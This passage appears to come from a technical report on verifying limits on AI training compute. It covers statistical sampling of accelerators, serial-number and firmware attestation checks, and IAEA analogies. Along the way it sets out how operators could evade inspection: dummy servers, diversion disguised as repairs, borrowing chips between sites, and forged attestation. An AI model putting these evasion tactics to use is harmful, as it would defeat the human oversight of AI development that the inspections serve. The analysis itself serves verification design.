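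Scher and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' case but still propose numerical limits on training, which they call guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the threshold for a ban a little below the size of near-frontier training runs in August 2025, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would also restrict research into those algorithms, arguing that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. The treaty would therefore have to keep its own limit from becoming outdated, which the IAEA never had to do for plutonium.

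Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared facilities. They expect that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites will fail first. They think control inside known sites will hold up better because inspectors and devices monitor each chip. That reasoning does not apply to sampling, which leaves most chips unchecked. If inspectors rely on sampling alone, a lower limit weakens control inside declared facilities too.

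Revising the limit regularly would help only if the revisions came in time. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Suppose they cannot agree, inspectors keep checking 218 accelerators at the imaginary facility, and the computation needed to produce the same dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year. The chance of catching the smallest year-long run that could produce the model would then drop from 90 per cent to 54 per cent after one year and 23 per cent after two.

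## How is a sampled accelerator matched to the declared list?

Suppose the random draw picks an accelerator that the operator has listed under hall 3, rack 412, tray 7, position 2, with its model and serial number. The inspector has to check whether that accelerator is in that position and whether it is a working accelerator.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe such a check for a related purpose, confirming that AI chips exported from the United States stay where the buyer said they would be. Before the visit, the company sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare them with the inventory and with the government's own records. Avellar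 and Grunewald also want inspectors to test that the equipment runs and check the labels for signs of tampering.

### Reading the serial number

The inspector uses the rack map to find the seventh tray of rack 412. The quick way to read the serial number is electronically. NVIDIA's (2025) guide to the GB200 rack describes small controllers in each compute tray that operators reach over a management network, separate from the one used for computation. An inspector with access to that network could probably query a tray in seconds without interrupting a training run. But the reply passes through the operator's equipment, and another computer could send it instead. A report signed by the accelerator is harder to fake.

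The slow way is to open the rack, which requires shutting down the tray. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* instructions, a trained technician powers off the tray, disconnects its cables, slides it out and puts it on a lift. The instructions also include draining the coolant with compressed air, which takes about five minutes, but an inspector who only wants to look could probably skip this step because it prepares a faulty tray for shipping.

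Lenovo gives no total time. If each tray takes half an hour from shutdown to restart, which is a guess, checking 231 accelerators would take about 115 hours, or three working days for five teams (own arithmetic). Checking accelerators in the same tray together would save almost no time, because nearly every accelerator in the sample is in a different tray. Once the tray is on the lift, the inspector can read its labels and count the accelerators, but a technician may still have to remove a cold plate before the inspector can see a number on the chip itself.

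Shutting down the tray also lets the inspector test whether it holds the accelerator that has been replying over the network. If it does, the replies should stop. An operator could program a different accelerator to stop replying at the right moment, but would have to prepare for it.

Another way to examine a chip closely is to ask the owner to send it in at short notice, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. They rate such requests as highly effective, though nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

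### Stickers and sales records

A printed serial number is weak evidence on its own because its sticker can be removed and reapplied. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment over servers that had allegedly gone to China without a licence. According to the indictment, which has not yet been tested in court, the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers for inspection after the real ones had left. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to take serial number stickers off and put them on again. TechRadar reports that the auditor for the first inspection was allegedly elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by the buyer, and received photos and videos of the dummies.

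A larger sample would not have helped there. If every server in a warehouse is a dummy, an inspector can discover the fraud by opening one and trying to run it, but not by reading a thousand stickers. A working data centre is harder to fake because dummies draw no power and do no computing. Still, an operator who replaced only 1,000 of 100,008 accelerators with dummies might go undetected if inspectors checked only the labels.

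The serial number also has to match the manufacturer's records, since an operator could invent both the list and the stickers. The manufacturer can say whether it issued that number, for which model, and which customer bought the chip. That customer is often a distributor or reseller, so the manufacturer's records may not link the chip to the facility. Avellar and Grunewald would trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and delivery records, but they expect this to catch only cheaters of low or moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged.

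Government records have gaps too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show how much has been shipped over time, not what is on a site today. The bureau already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one special programme. AI treaty inspectors would need something similar from every declared facility.

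### Checking in both directions

Sampling from the list can reveal missing accelerators but not undeclared ones. If the operator has installed 14 extra racks with 1,008 undeclared accelerators, even checking all 100,008 entries on the list would miss them.

To find undeclared accelerators, inspectors have to start from the floor, choosing positions, reading what is there and looking it up on the list. With 1,403 racks in the building, a random sample of 231 positions has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one undeclared accelerator (own arithmetic). Counting the racks would reveal the discrepancy faster, because the list has only 1,389. Sampling positions is more useful when the extra accelerators are in places the operator has described as empty or out of service.

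One sample can check for both missing and undeclared accelerators. Inspectors would number every position in the building, including the supposedly empty ones and the shelves where spares are kept, and make sure every accelerator on the list has a position. They would then draw a sample from the numbered positions. A missing accelerator shows up as an empty position that should be full, and an undeclared one as a full position that should be empty.

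This still leaves rooms that the inspectors never see. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's power use with what its declared chips should draw. At the imaginary facility, 14 extra racks would add about 1.9 megawatts to 189, or 1 per cent (own arithmetic). Changes in workload can alter power use by more than that, so the comparison might reveal a hidden hall but probably not 14 racks.

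Sampling from sales records can also find accelerators missing from the declared list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of AI chips, from manufacture to destruction. If a manufacturer sold an accelerator that no facility declares, someone has to explain where it went.

### One accelerator at two sites

An operator with two sites could sell 1,000 accelerators from the second site and borrow 1,000 from the first whenever inspectors visit the second. If inspectors visit the two sites a month apart, both look complete. To counter this kind of borrowing, the IAEA simultaneously inspects facilities of the same type, as well as facilities linked in one fuel cycle, such as a reactor and the plant that makes its fuel.

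If inspectors visit two sites like the imaginary one on the same day, the operator can no longer hide the 1,000 missing accelerators and can only choose how many are missing at each site. With 231 checks at each site, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, however the operator splits the missing accelerators between the sites (own arithmetic).

Serial numbers make borrowing harder for accelerators than for uranium powder. Borrowed accelerators have the wrong numbers for the second site, so the operator has to fake labels and electronic replies, or put the same numbers on both lists. A computer can search all the lists for repeated numbers before inspectors travel.

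Advance notice gives an operator time to borrow accelerators from another site. The IAEA normally announces routine inspections at least 24 hours ahead where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week ahead elsewhere. A week is probably enough to move 14 racks of equipment by lorry. The IAEA may carry out some inspections without notice, and at fuel fabrication plants it can replace simultaneous inspections with short-notice random ones. Between visits, the operator reports receipts, shipments and stocks to a secure electronic mailbox, sometimes daily. If AI operators reported every tray movement like this, borrowed accelerators would be at the wrong site with no reported transfer to explain it.

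The IAEA uses seals and cameras to guard against double counting inside one building and to "freeze" material that inspectors have yet to check. Inspectors could likewise seal each rack after choosing the sample and open it only for the check.

### Honest mistakes

The number of wrong entries on an honest operator's list depends partly on how often accelerators fail. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on 16,384 H100s. That scales to about 47 a day for 100,000 accelerators (own arithmetic).

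Many failures leave the list unchanged because the same accelerator is soon working again. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors in a University of Illinois system with 1,168 accelerators. Resets or reboots cleared many of the faults, though staff replaced accelerators that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory. In a cluster at the Chinese company ByteDance, hardware faults made up 41 per cent of maintenance tickets and software faults 46 per cent, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of these failures needed repair by the supplier.

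Operators rarely publish how many accelerators they replace, although inspectors would find that figure more useful. The repair procedures in NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* cover parts such as power supplies and cache drives, while Lenovo has customers return a faulty compute tray whole, so one failed accelerator may lead to the replacement of three working ones as well, changing four entries on the list. If technicians at the imaginary facility replaced ten trays a day, one for every five estimated failures, they would change 40 entries a day. If the list were five days behind, 200 entries, or 0.2 per cent, would be wrong at any time (own arithmetic).

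Even when the declared list is correct, accelerators under repair might not respond to an inspector's electronic query. Cui and colleagues found that each server in their study was available 99.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 500 of the imaginary facility's accelerators would be out of service at any moment.

Spares also complicate matching. Cui and colleagues estimate that operators of large systems need 5 to 20 per cent more equipment than the work requires, to cover for failures. For the imaginary facility, that would be at least 5,000 spare accelerators, about five times as many as a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Inspectors would do best to treat the spares as a separate stratum. If 1,000 of 5,000 spares are missing, 12 checks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap (own arithmetic).

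### How many mismatches to accept

If 0.5 per cent of entries are wrong through honest mistakes, a sample of 230 contains at least one of them about 68 per cent of the time. A rule that fails a facility for a single mismatch would fail an honest operator about two times out of three. The IAEA generally keeps the false alarm probability, the chance that a compliant facility fails, to about 1 per cent.

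One remedy is to raise the acceptance number above zero. Inspectors then need a larger sample to avoid missing too many violators. The table shows plans that distinguish a facility with 0.2 per cent innocent errors from one where 1 per cent of entries are wrong. Under each plan, the second facility has about a 10 per cent chance of passing (own arithmetic).

| Mismatches accepted | Sample size | Chance of failing the honest facility |
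|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 37% |
| 1 | 390 | 18% |
| 2 | 530 | 9% |
| 3 | 670 | 5% |

With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, inspectors who visited 100 honest facilities a year would wrongly fail about five of them. To reduce the rate to the IAEA's 1 per cent, they would have to check about 1,050 accelerators and accept up to six mismatches.

These plans depend on a good estimate of the innocent error rate. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, an honest facility fails the 670-check plan 43 per cent of the time. Telling a rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 1 per cent would take about 2,480 checks, with up to 18 mismatches allowed, if the risks of failing the first and passing the second stay at 5 and 10 per cent.

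It takes much less work to keep the errors down in the first place. If the operator who replaces ten trays a day updated the list daily, only about 40 entries would be wrong at any time. Inspectors could then check 231 accelerators and accept no mismatches, with only a 9 per cent chance of a false alarm. Operators can also test their own lists. A US rule for plants with weapons-usable nuclear material, reproduced by FindLaw, requires plant operators to verify items by statistical sampling, with at least a 99 per cent chance of detecting a specified loss. They have 30 days to verify the most sensitive category of items in vaults. To have a 99 per cent chance of noticing 1,000 wrong entries, an AI operator would have to check 460 accelerators.

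Sampling in two stages also saves work. The IAEA calculates a follow-up sample when the original sample turns up one or more defects. At the imaginary facility, inspectors could first check 330 accelerators, passing the facility if all match and failing it if four or more do not. If one, two or three do not match, they check another 370 and pass the facility if total mismatches are no more than three. The risks are the same as in the single sample of 670, but an honest operator with 0.2 per cent errors passes at the first stage about half the time, and the average number of checks falls to about 510 (own arithmetic). The operator must not be able to correct the list or refill empty slots between stages, which is another reason to seal the racks first.

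### Diversion disguised as repair

Any tolerance for innocent errors also protects some cheating. Suppose the operator has 200 innocent errors and also diverts 100 accelerators. A sample of 670 has a 49 per cent chance of including at least one of the 100, but if inspectors accept up to three mismatches, the facility fails only 14 per cent of the time. An operator who kept flawless records and diverted 200 accelerators would pass 95 per cent of the time, the same rate as an honest facility with 200 errors. In a year, those 200 accelerators could complete a run of almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold at which several proposals would require a licence.

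Inspectors can avoid this by asking the operator to explain every mismatch and accepting only explanations they can verify. This is manageable because, even if 0.5 per cent of entries are wrong, a sample of 231 contains on average little more than one mismatch. A real repair also leaves records. ByteDance's tickets record the affected accelerator, the type of fault and the time it occurred. The old serial number should appear in the supplier's records of returned equipment, and the new one in its delivery records. If the operator cannot produce such evidence for a missing accelerator, the facility fails, even if there is only one mismatch.

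The operator could still report working accelerators as broken and send them to a hidden site, with a genuine ticket for each, so inspectors would have to sample the repairs as well. Ten trays a day come to 14,600 accelerators a year. If 1,000 of them never reached the supplier, inspectors who traced 34 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing accelerator (own arithmetic). They should ask to see some of the returned trays rather than rely on the supplier's word, since one of the people charged in the smuggling case was a co-founder of the company that made the servers.

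## Should inspectors sample single accelerators or whole racks?

A random sample of 230 accelerators at the imaginary facility falls in about 212 of its 1,389 racks, so inspectors must go to a new rack for almost every accelerator they check. Each time, they must find the rack, break its seal and wait for a technician to connect them. Once connected, they could read the rack's other 71 accelerators with little extra work.

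Suppose getting into a rack takes 15 minutes and each electronic reading takes 10 seconds (both guesses). The sample of 230 accelerators would then take about 54 hours, nearly all of it spent getting into racks, while reading all 144 accelerators in two racks would take 54 minutes (own arithmetic). Whether two racks can replace the larger sample depends on how the missing accelerators are distributed.

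### Drawing racks first

In *two-stage sampling*, inspectors draw containers at random and then draw items from inside them. The IAEA's glossary lists it among the commonly used sampling plans and gives fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) in baskets as an example. In a data centre, the containers would be racks and the items would be accelerators. Inspectors have to choose how many racks to open and how many accelerators to read in each. If they read every accelerator in the chosen racks, the method is called cluster sampling.

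The operator learns which racks the inspectors want before learning which accelerators. Inspectors should therefore randomly select the accelerators only when they are standing at the open rack, so that nobody has time to replace a particular tray.

### Two ways to lose 1,000 accelerators

Suppose first that the operator has replaced all 1,008 accelerators in 14 racks with dummies. If inspectors read complete racks, each rack counts as one item, and the sample-size formula applies to 1,389 items, 14 of them defective. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors need to read 211 racks, or 15,192 accelerators.

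Now suppose that the operator has taken one accelerator from each of 1,000 racks. A rack chosen at random has a 72 per cent chance of being one of them, and reading every accelerator in it is certain to reveal the gap. Reading two complete racks raises the chance of detection to 92 per cent.

A simple random sample of 230 accelerators has about a 90 per cent chance of including a defect, whether the defects are scattered or concentrated in whole racks, because that chance depends only on how many defects there are. When whole racks are missing, the 212 racks it covers are as effective for detection as the 211 complete racks in the cluster sample. One reading per rack is enough in that case, so almost 15,000 of the cluster sample's readings add no information.

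Plant inspectors have the same problem with boxes of fruit, because insects often gather in a few of them. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, warns that inspecting whole boxes catches clustered pests less often than intended. An international standard on sampling plant shipments states that clustering always lowers the chance of finding pests. The manual contradicts this, citing two studies in which simple random sampling reached its intended detection rate whether or not the pests were clustered.

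The table compares four plans for the imaginary facility (own arithmetic).

| Racks opened | Accelerators read in each | Total read | Chance of detection, 14 whole racks missing | Chance of detection, one missing from each of 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 144 | 2% | 92% |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 46% | 91% |
| 230 | 1 | 230 | 92% | 90% |
| 211 | 72 | 15,192 | 90% | almost 100% |

Reading one accelerator in each of 230 different racks is the only low-effort plan in the table that works in both cases, and it also works in every case between them. The inspectors do worst when every rack has the same share missing, and even then the chance of finding nothing is 0.99^230, or about 10 per cent.

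### How much another reading in the same rack is worth

Accelerators in the same rack tend to be in the same state. They usually arrive together, run the same firmware and lose power together, and an operator who wants usable hardware may well take a whole rack. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ. It is 1 if all the accelerators in a rack are always in the same state, and 0 if the state of one gives no information about the others.

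The cost of this similarity is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Suppose that inspectors read m accelerators in a rack and each reading has variance σ². If the readings were independent, their sum would have variance mσ². But each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², so the variance is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by mσ² gives:

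design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 72 accelerators per rack (m = 72) and a within-rack correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 8.1. Inspectors who read whole racks would need about 1,860 accelerators, or 26 racks, to estimate the share of defective accelerators as precisely as 230 independent readings would. If they read only four accelerators in each rack, the design effect falls to 1.3, and they would need about 300 accelerators in 75 racks.

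The two ways of losing 1,000 accelerators are the extremes. When whole racks are missing, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 72, so reading all 72 accelerators in a rack gives no more information than reading one. When each of 1,000 racks has lost exactly one accelerator, ρ is about −0.01, because finding one gap in a rack means there are no others. The design effect is then 0.28, so another reading in the same rack gives more information than one in a new rack.

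Clustering increases the required sample less when inspectors want to detect a defect than when they want a precise estimate. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Sampling Special Nuclear Materials in Multi-Container Lots* (1987) helps plant staff choose how many containers to sample to minimize random measurement error, whereas an inspector looking for diversion needs to find only one defect. Under NAPPO's approximate formula for detection, which assumes that the share of infested items varies from box to box, clustering multiplies the required sample by mθ / ln(1 + mθ), where θ = ρ/(1 − ρ). For m = 72 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.6, compared with 8.1 for a precise estimate, and inspectors need about 840 accelerators in 12 racks (own arithmetic).

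Both formulas need a value for ρ. The manual suggests taking one from published studies or estimating it from past inspections of similar shipments. In a simulation with ρ set at 0.1, 600 samples from a single shipment were not enough to estimate ρ, and the estimates became usable only with more than 30 or 40 shipments.

Inspectors of AI facilities could collect that much data over several years and still not know ρ for deliberate diversion. Past inspections would show how accidental faults cluster, for instance when a coolant leak stops a rack. But an operator diverting accelerators chooses where to take them from, and can choose after learning how the inspectors sample. If inspectors read 12 complete racks because ρ was 0.1 in the past, an operator who empties 14 racks has only about an 11 per cent chance of being caught. A plan for catching deliberate diversion should therefore work for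 any value of ρ.

### Look at every rack, open some of them

Inspectors can open fewer racks if they first rule out the most concentrated diversions. They would begin by walking past all 1,389 racks to look for empty slots, which would take three people a day at one minute per rack. They would notice missing racks and missing trays, but not a dummy or a single accelerator missing from a closed tray. If the racks report their power draw, inspectors could also open every rack that draws much less than its neighbours.

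Suppose that this first look exposes any rack in which more than half the accelerators are missing or fake. An operator who wants 1,000 accelerators can then take at most 36 from each rack, and has to spread the diversion over at least 28 racks. The inspectors open 126 racks at random and read three accelerators in each, all in different trays. If a rack has lost 36 accelerators, three readings miss all the gaps at most one time in eight. The chance of finding nothing in the whole facility is then about

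(1 − 126/1,389 × 7/8)^28 ≈ 0.10

If the operator takes one accelerator from each of 1,000 racks instead, the same plan has a 98 per cent chance of detecting this. Without the first look, the plan would have only a 74 per cent chance of catching an operator who filled 14 racks with dummies (own arithmetic).

This plan reads 378 accelerators in 126 racks, compared with 230 accelerators if inspectors read one in each of 230 racks. It saves time if inspectors read the accelerators electronically. If every reading means pulling out a tray, at the half-hour guessed earlier, it takes 189 hours of work instead of 115. The operator might still prefer it, because each rack works as a single machine and removing one tray probably interrupts all 72 accelerators. This plan would then interrupt 9,072 accelerators instead of 16,560.

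An operator can also keep a violation just below the level that a quick first check would detect. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, studied a similar problem for the pools where reactors store used fuel. Their inspectors draw assemblies one by one and measure each as a whole, rather than sampling in two stages. But someone diverting fuel can still choose between taking many rods from a few assemblies and a few rods from many.

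One of their examples is a pond of 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 rods and about 2 kilograms of plutonium. To collect 8 kilograms, a diverter could empty four assemblies or take one rod from each of 384. An experienced inspector can check an assembly in three seconds with a viewing device, but this detects only the loss of all the rods. A digital camera takes about a minute and detects a loss of 30 per cent or more. A scanner that can detect a single missing rod takes seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly into it.

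The diverter's best choice against the camera is to take 28 rods, just under 30 per cent, from each of 14 assemblies. Krieger and colleagues calculate that inspectors would therefore need 379 scans, 543 checks with the camera and 172 with the viewing device for a 90 per cent chance of detection. The measurements alone would take an experienced inspector 53 hours, which they call unrealistic.

In the data centre, the corresponding limit is the largest share of a rack that can be missing without inspectors noticing at first look. If they could reliably notice when a quarter of a rack was missing, the operator would have to spread 1,000 missing accelerators over at least 56 racks to avoid notice. Inspectors who read three accelerators in each rack could then open 97 racks instead of 126 (own arithmetic). They would have to test the first look on racks with known gaps before relying on either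 figure.

### Strata by hall and by type

A facility of this size probably has several halls. If there are ten, each with about 139 racks, inspectors could treat each hall as a stratum and check 24 accelerators in it. As with the separate strata for training and answering queries, this adds few checks (240 instead of 231) and keeps the 90 per cent chance of finding at least one defect if there are 1,000. Inspectors could also finish one hall and seal it before starting the next.

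But the result applies only to the whole facility. NAPPO describes a shipment with 20,000 items from one supplier and 40,000 from another. Inspectors can divide a sample of 600 between the two lots in proportion, 200 and 400, provided that a pest in either lot counts against the whole shipment. Similarly, an unexplained gap in one hall should count against all ten. If 1 per cent of the accelerators in one hall are missing, 24 checks there have only a 21 per cent chance of detecting this. To clear each hall separately at that level, inspectors would need 228 checks per hall, or 2,280 in total (own arithmetic). This might be worthwhile if different companies rent the halls and one should not suffer for another's violation.

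Stratifying by accelerator type matters more, because an operator who uses only the fastest accelerators needs fewer of them than the average speed suggests. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) worked out how the IAEA could adjust a sample when the items in a stratum hold different amounts of material. Inspectors who know each accelerator's type can put each type in its own stratum instead.

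In the earlier example, where half the accelerators were H100s and half were three times as fast, a single sample of 146 had only a 79 per cent chance of catching a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP on the fast ones. If inspectors treat each type as a separate stratum, they plan for 1,057 defects among the fast accelerators and 3,171 among the H100s. This takes 109 checks of the fast accelerators and 37 of the H100s. The total is still 146, but the chance of detection is at least 90 per cent however the operator divides the run between the two types (own arithmetic).

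### Why not every tenth rack?

Opening every tenth rack along the rows would be simpler. NAPPO recommends systematic sampling for clustered pests because evenly spaced samples are more likely to hit a cluster. The same holds for accelerators if the missing ones are next to each other. If the operator has filled 14 neighbouring racks with dummies, inspectors who open every tenth rack are certain to find at least one of them. A random sample of the same size, 139 racks, has only a 77 per cent chance of including one.

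But an operator can exploit a fixed interval between racks just as easily as one between slots. If the dummies are ten racks apart, inspectors have only one chance in ten of finding any, while the random sample still has a 77 per cent chance. Regular spacing can also skew the sample when no one is cheating. If the rows are ten racks long, inspectors might see only the racks at the end of each row, which may have different cooling or a different use.

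Inspectors can keep most of the benefit by choosing one rack at random from each successive group of ten. If the 14 dummy racks are next to each other, the chance of finding one is at least 91 per cent. If the operator spaces them ten apart, the chance is 77 per cent, the same as with the random sample, and no other arrangement makes it lower (own arithmetic).

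## How can firmware be checked when one test may miss tampering?

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that inspectors recognise every defect they examine. This is close to true for an empty slot or a wrong serial number. But an accelerator with altered firmware is in the right slot, has the right serial number and still computes, so an inspector may examine it and notice nothing. Plans for checking firmware therefore have to allow for tests that miss tampering.

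### What firmware does

Firmware is the code that runs on an accelerator's small control processors, which are separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic. According to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, some of this code comes from flash memory. The rest comes through the driver, the software the host computer uses to operate the accelerator.

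Firmware runs beneath the operator's own programs, so an agreement could use it to record or restrict what those programs do. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware would interrupt the accelerator at random moments and log a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. Firmware can also enforce limits, and Shavit notes that NVIDIA has already used a similar mechanism to restrict cryptocurrency mining on its chips.

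Neither use works if the operator can install different firmware. Shavit therefore proposes that manufacturers sign only versions that log properly and that the hardware reject unsigned ones. Manufacturers may already have signed versions without logging, so the accelerators might also need to block a return to older versions. An operator could run the wrong firmware all year and install the right one just before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit suggests accelerators may have to prove at an earlier date that they have the update.

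### How remote attestation works

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell accelerator is manufactured with a private signing key that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. A certificate from NVIDIA lets other people check signatures made with that key without knowing the key itself.

When an accelerator starts, its hardware takes cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, called measurements, which change if anyone alters the code. To request a report, an inspector sends the accelerator a random number, called a nonce. The accelerator then signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements. The nonce proves that the report is new, so the operator cannot send a copy of an old one.

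The inspector then compares the measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. NVIDIA generates them for each new version of the firmware or driver. The inspector can use NVIDIA's online service to make the comparison or run a verification program locally. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results: whether the nonce and signature are correct, whether the certificate has expired or NVIDIA has revoked it, which firmware and driver versions the accelerator runs, and whether its debugging functions are on. Together, these results produce a single pass or fail.

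A pass shows only that the firmware is genuine, which would not be enough for an arms control inspector. NVIDIA's reference values are public, and a page by the IETF, which sets internet standards, shows how to download them. An inspectorate would need its own shorter list of only the versions that keep the logs the agreement requires. It would also have to examine those versions, since Shavit warns that a manufacturer and an operator could collude to build in a way to switch off the logging.

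The check also covers less than its name may suggest. It still passed after the developer who started the forum thread modified a part of the driver that runs on the host computer. Inspectors who want to verify that software need another method.

### Which accelerators support it

NVIDIA has authenticated firmware at start-up since the V100, but attested start-up came only with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation for Hopper and the two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin. The imaginary facility's racks hold Blackwell accelerators. NVIDIA also gives the minimum firmware for its protected computing mode on the H20 and H800, so the method extends to accelerators designed for the Chinese market.

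AMD advertises attestation for its MI350 series, along with a secure start-up that runs only trusted firmware. If an operator used accelerators from different manufacturers, inspectors would have to handle several report formats and sets of reference values. Older accelerators cannot perform attestation. When Shavit wrote in 2023, owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary hardware.

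### If every accelerator can report, why sample?

The case for a full electronic census is strong. NVIDIA already offers a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that attests every Blackwell or Rubin accelerator in a customer's data centres, daily or on demand. A small program on each host computer collects the signed reports and sends them to NVIDIA for checking. NVIDIA based the service partly on its experience running hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so 100,008 would not be unusually many.

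A census with a perfect test would always find a single altered accelerator in the imaginary facility, because it checks every one. Inspectors using a sample would have to test 90,008 accelerators to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The inspectorate can repeat the census as often as it likes without anyone opening a tray or stopping a training run. NVIDIA's service is voluntary and the customer installs it, so a treaty body would need its own version, with nonces that it chooses and results that go directly to it.

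Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms. On some Hopper accelerators, a diagnostic procedure permanently turns off faulty memory channels to keep the device usable. This changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than a certain version then report a mismatch even without tampering. If one accelerator in a thousand had a harmless fault of this kind, a census of the imaginary facility would produce about 100 failures, while a sample of 461 would produce about 0.5 on average (own arithmetic). Inspectors could update the driver, repeat the check and physically examine any accelerators that still failed.

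The main objection, raised by Shavit, is that an operator with unlimited physical access to the accelerators can undermine the reports. Shavit thinks the reports may still deter most operators, but perhaps not a state with large resources. Scher and Thiergart likewise doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such states. They see the private key as the main weakness, since anyone who obtained it could forge statements from the accelerator.

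Whole racks are also difficult to check. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), list the problems that remain in attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one system, including how to bind the parts together so that no device can answer in place of another. Operators also have everyday trouble with attestation. VentureBeat reports that 84 per cent of respondents to a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC had difficulty validating it.

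The physical sample tests whether the reports collected in the census are true. Inspectors would collect signed reports from all 100,008 accelerators before drawing the sample, so the operator would have to make every report convincing without knowing which accelerators they will check. Each sampled accelerator would go to a laboratory, where specialists would look for signs of tampering and compare the firmware with the report. Shavit suggests making tampering easier to spot by using packaging that shows when someone has opened it. Scher and Thiergart describe a retrofit that puts a secure processor next to each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think one version could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors could then concentrate on checking the enclosures.

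### Allowing for a test that sometimes misses

The *identification probability*, written κ, is the chance that a test recognises a defect once the item is in the sample. If inspectors check n of N accelerators, a particular defective one is in the sample with probability n/N, and the test then recognises it with probability κ. The chance that they catch it is therefore κn/N, and the chance that it escapes is 1 − κn/N. For r defects, the chance of missing them all is approximately

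(1 − κn/N)^r

With κ = 1, the formula becomes the IAEA's approximation. Huber's satellite search provides an independent check. Its test recognises a warhead 90 per cent of the time. If a random tenth of the satellites are tested and there are five warheads, the formula gives a 37.6 per cent chance of detection, close to Huber's 37 per cent.

Since κ and n appear only as a product, a test half as good needs twice as many accelerators. The table gives the sample size needed for a 90 per cent chance of detection at the imaginary facility (own arithmetic).

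| Defects in the facility | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 231 | 461 | 2,301 |
| 100 | 2,277 | 4,553 | 22,765 |
| 10 | 20,569 | 41,138 | more than the site has |

In the last cell, with ten defects and κ = 0.1, even a census would not be enough, because checking every accelerator once gives a 65 per cent chance of recognising at least one defect. With 1,000 defects, a census reaches 90 per cent if κ is at least 0.0023, so a very poor test can still expose widespread tampering if inspectors use it on every accelerator.

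κ can be low because of when a test is run, as well as because of the test itself. Suppose each altered accelerator runs the forbidden firmware a tenth of the time and the approved version otherwise. Even a report that always identifies the running firmware correctly has κ = 0.1 if inspectors request it at a random moment. If they request a report from the same accelerator once a day for 30 days, at times the operator cannot predict, they have a 96 per cent chance of catching the forbidden version at least once (own arithmetic). One advantage of the census is that it can repeat the check this often, which a yearly visit cannot do.

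Shavit's sample-size formula includes a similar factor, κ, the chance that an accelerator used in a forbidden run has logged at least one fingerprint. Logging happens at random, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, so over 30 days this chance is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. Using this value raises the sample for 1,000 defects only from 231 to 243 (own arithmetic). The formula does not account for an inspector who examines a tampered accelerator and fails to detect the tampering.

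### When every test misses in the same way

The formula assumes that misses are independent, meaning that missing one defective accelerator doesn't change the chance of missing another. That is reasonable for a scanner that sometimes gives a blurred picture, but much less so for attestation, because an operator who can falsify the report for one accelerator can probably use the same method on all of them.

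Suppose inspectors think there is an even chance that the operator has a method that beats every electronic check. If they check 461 accelerators, their chance of detection is about 50 per cent, not the 90 per cent they might expect from writing this as κ = 0.5. Checking all 100,008 would not raise it, so they would need a different kind of test to improve their chance.

### Many cheap checks and a few thorough ones

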